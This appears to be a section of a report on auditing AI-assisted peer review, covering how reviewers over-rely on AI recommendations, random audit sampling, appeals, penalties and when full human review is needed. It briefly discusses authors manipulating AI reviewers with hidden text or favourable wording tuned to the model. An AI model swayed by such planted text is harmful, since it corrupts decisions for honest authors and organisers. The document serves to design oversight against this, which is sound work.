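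*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, though it comes from outside academic publishing. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with a written explanation. Those with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those working alone, especially when it was to reject. Both groups with AI also made better decisions, so some of this agreement was justified. But the explanations increased agreement without improving decisions, and Lane and colleagues warn that they may lead people to reject promising unconventional ideas.

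This is a concern for triage, where a wrong rejection may be final. Choosing senior checkers may not solve it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report by much of the same team, found that AI explanations shifted subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

If reviewers rely on an AI review, adding more reviewers will not cancel its errors. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who gives weight ω to the AI review. Suppose the reviewer's score is a weighted average, (1 − ω)S + ωZ, where S is the reviewer's own assessment and Z is the AI's. If manipulation raises Z by two points and ω is 0.3, every reviewer's score rises by 0.6, and so does the average, however many reviewers there are. Gans suggests showing the AI review to only one reviewer. With three reviewers, the average would then rise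 by only 0.2.

Gans also proposes an experiment a journal could run without knowing which papers are good. The journal would randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI report and compare how much reviewers disagree with and without it. More agreement among those who saw the report would suggest they had lost some independence, though it could also mean the report had helped them notice the same real faults.

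### What a useful audit includes

An audit should draw papers at random from everything the AI reviewed, including papers it helped reject. Otherwise the audit cannot reveal wrong rejections. AI triage at Agents4Science and at some funders had this limitation.

At least two specialists should then judge each sampled paper without seeing the AI review, the decision or the reason for its selection. After recording their judgements, they can open the AI review and the original file to look for the cause of any difference. Specialists are needed because an auditor without their knowledge may have little basis for overruling a confident review. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed earlier work in which people had successfully overseen AI models, and found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not.

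The auditors should also work without AI, because human reviews may already be losing their independence. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems raised in each ICLR review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The average overlap between two reviews, measured as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged ones. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and Gusev does not claim that AI caused the whole change.

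A second model would be a poor substitute for human auditors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a model that assessed other reviewers' criticisms tended to repeat its first judgement across criticisms of the same paper. For one paper, it rated three similar criticisms significant for nearly identical reasons, while experts consistently rated them only marginally significant.

Organisers can audit a larger share of the papers on which the AI and human scores differ widely, since these are more likely to contain errors, but they must then weight the results by the size of each group. For example, an organiser might find a wide difference in 1,000 of 10,000 papers, audit 200 of these and find 20 errors, then audit 180 of the other 9,000 and find nine. The estimated totals are 100 errors in the smaller group and 450 in the larger one, or 5.5% of all papers. Dividing the 29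 errors by the 380 audits would give 7.6%. Most errors in this example are in papers where the scores were close, so auditing only disagreements would miss them. It would also miss cases where the same wording swayed both the AI and the human reviewers, because their scores would be close.

For every AI review, the organiser should keep the submitted file, the text the model received, the exact model version, the prompt and the output. Without these records, an auditor who finds a bad review cannot tell whether the author, the file conversion or a change by the model's supplier caused it. Records also matter because people can't reliably recognise AI reviews. In Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, people who assessed reviews were only 39% accurate at identifying AI-generated ones. Both researchers work for a company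 that develops an AI reviewing tool, but this result does not favour their product.

Organisers should publish how many papers they audited, how they chose them, and how often the AI review led to a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. From a single accuracy figure, readers might not notice that a system accepts nearly everything and so rarely rejects a good paper. Organisers can publish these rates without naming any paper or revealing the prompt.

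### Responsibility and appeals

An audit checks only a sample of reviews, so authors whose reviews aren't sampled need another way to correct mistakes. Bhargava and colleagues propose that authors see the AI's assessment and write a short response before human reviewers begin. An author could then point out that the model had misread a table, and the reviewers would see the correction along with the mistake. This takes less effort than an appeal after rejection, but it works only if someone reads the response.

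An appeal should go to a person who took no part in the original decision, reads the paper before the AI review, and has the power to change the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition for meaningful oversight called tracing, which means that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. ICML's 2026 rules met part of this condition by making reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. When an organiser commissions the AI review, no reviewer is responsible for it, so the organiser has to name someone who is.

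Appeals cannot replace random audits. Only rejected authors have a reason to appeal, so appeals will never uncover a paper accepted because of an inflated review.

### How well a small audit deters manipulation

Suppose, for illustration, that a conference receives 20,000 papers, of which 200 are manipulated, and audits a random 5%. The sample will contain about ten manipulated papers. If auditors detect 80% of those, they will catch about eight, and each manipulator's risk of being caught is 5% × 80% = 4%.

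The audit would almost certainly reveal that manipulation was happening, since the chance of catching none of the 200 is about 0.03%. But each author who manipulated a review would have only a 4% chance of being caught. Suppose manipulation raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. If V is the value of an acceptance to the author and P is the total harm to the author from being caught, manipulation stops being worthwhile when 0.04P is greater than 0.20V. To deter manipulation, the harm from being caught must therefore be more than five times the value of an acceptance.

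In general, if the organiser audits a fraction a of papers, auditors detect a fraction d of the manipulated papers they audit, and manipulation raises the chance of acceptance by g, the penalty must exceed gV/(ad). The table uses a fixed g of 20 percentage points.

| Share audited | Risk of being caught, 80% detection | Penalty must exceed | Risk of being caught, 20% detection | Penalty must exceed |
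|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 5 acceptances | 1% | 20 acceptances |
| 10% | 8% | 2.5 acceptances | 2% | 10 acceptances |
| 25% | 20% | 1 acceptance | 5% | 4 acceptances |
| 100% | 80% | 0.25 acceptances | 20% | 1 acceptance |

For an author who normally gets one paper a year into the conference, a penalty worth five acceptances means a ban of more than five years. Damage to the author's reputation could make a shorter ban sufficient. The risk also grows with repeated attempts, and someone who manipulates ten submissions has about a 34% chance of being caught at least once.

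The organiser could deter manipulation more effectively with the same 1,000 audits by auditing only accepted papers. If the conference accepts 5,000 papers, the audits would cover 20% of them. An author whose chance of acceptance had risen from 25% to 45% would then face a 45% × 20% × 80%, or 7.2%, risk of being caught. But this would leave no audits for finding wrongly rejected papers, so the organiser has to decide how many to use for each purpose.

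Heavy penalties also make false accusations more damaging. Because manipulation is rare, auditors who wrongly suspected 1% of honest papers would accuse about ten honest authors in this example while catching eight manipulators. Auditors should therefore investigate a suspicion further and let the author reply before any penalty, just as ICML had a person check every match its trap produced.

### What a clean audit proves

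An audit that finds no manipulation only puts an upper limit on how common it is. If 1% of papers are manipulated and auditors never miss one, the chance that 300 randomly chosen papers all look clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An organiser with 300 clean audits can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A conference with 20,000 papers could still have the 200 manipulated papers in the example.

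An organiser needs more audits if the auditors miss some manipulation. If p is the rate of manipulation and d is the detection rate, the number needed is about 3/(pd). To support the same 1% limit, an organiser needs 375 clean audits with 80% detection and 1,500 with 20%. Only randomly chosen papers count towards these totals.

Nobody has established that auditors would detect 80% of manipulations. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If auditors did no better, a 1% limit would require about 23,700 clean audits, more than the conference has papers. Auditors looking for manipulation should do better than ordinary reviewers, especially if they have the original file and a scanner. An organiser can measure their detection rate by mixing altered papers into the sample without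 telling the auditors which they are.

### When the auditors disagree with each other

One objection to auditing is that human judgement is too inconsistent to serve as a standard. To test its own consistency, NeurIPS sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees in 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). It repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, and *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) still cites the 2021 result as evidence of how much decisions vary.

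*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that two committees reviewing the same papers in 2021 accepted 206 and 195 of them, and disagreed on 23.0%. These figures imply that only about 99 papers were accepted by both, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35% of papers. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but whether a paper was accepted still depended heavily on which committee reviewed it.

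An auditor's disagreement with an AI-supported decision is therefore weak evidence of an error. An AI reviewer as good as a human committee might also disagree with a second committee about 23% of the time. If 200 of 20,000 papers were manipulated, they could raise that rate by at most one percentage point. Even 1,000 audits would leave a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so comparing verdicts alone would not reveal the manipulation.

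Auditors can avoid this problem by recording faults that another person can verify, such as hidden text, a claim that the results do not support, or a statement in the AI review that contradicts the paper. Two specialists may disagree about a paper's importance but still agree that the review praised an experiment the paper does not contain. For broader judgements, the organiser can compare how much the AI disagrees with the auditors to how much the auditors disagree with each other. If the AI's disagreement is clearly larger, the AI is performing worse than another human would.

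### Favourable wording is harder to audit

Auditors, like automatic checks, can find hidden text more easily than favourable wording. They see only the final version of a reworded abstract, which may be accurate, and the wording that swayed the model might sway them too. The 20% detection rate in the table may be too high for this kind of manipulation, and no reasonable penalty would deter an author with a 1% risk of being caught.

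An audit can still measure the effect of manipulation without identifying who did it. If AI scores are well above blind human scores, and the gap is wider than it was for papers written before authors knew a model would read them, authors may have learned what the model rewards. A newer model version could cause the same change, so the organiser should run one version on both sets of papers. The organiser could then give the AI score less weight or stop using it for rejections. Either step would reduce the advantage of wording tuned to the model, without accusing authors who had only edited their papers.

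### Finding the auditors

An audit would need the same scarce reviewers whom AI was meant to relieve, but auditing a sample takes far less of their time than reviewing every paper. Without AI, a conference with 20,000 papers and four reviews each needs 80,000 human reviews. Auditing 5% of the papers with two reviewers each needs 2,000, or 2.5% as many. The organiser could afford to pay for these reviews and allow enough time for them. The time matters because a rushed audit would repeat the problem it was meant to find.

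Some venues already have much of the material they need for an audit. At AAAI-26, the first human reviewers wrote their reports without seeing the AI review, so the organisers could compare the two with little extra work. Where AI has replaced the human reviewers, there are no such reports, so the organisers have to find new auditors.

### Decisions that need full human review

Auditing 5% of decisions leaves about 95% of individual mistakes uncorrected. If a model wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applications, the audit would include about ten of them, and the other 190 rejections would stand unless the applicants appealed or the organiser reopened the whole round. Sampling is therefore suitable only when people can tolerate or easily reverse individual errors.

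Feedback on a draft, checks for missing sections and suggestions of possible reviewers meet that standard. A journal's early rejection might also meet it if the author quickly receives the reasons and can submit elsewhere. Rejection of a grant proposal usually does not, particularly when the call runs once a year or rejection bars the applicant from the next round. Papers that could change medical treatment also need full human review, because a wrong acceptance could harm patients who had no part in the process. Any accusation of misconduct needs full human review too.

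Full human review can still include AI. Participants in Lane and colleagues' experiment made better decisions with AI than without it, and a model may catch a statistical error that every human reviewer missed. When a decision requires full human review, at least one qualified person should read the whole paper or proposal, record a judgement before opening the AI review, and explain any later change of mind in writing.
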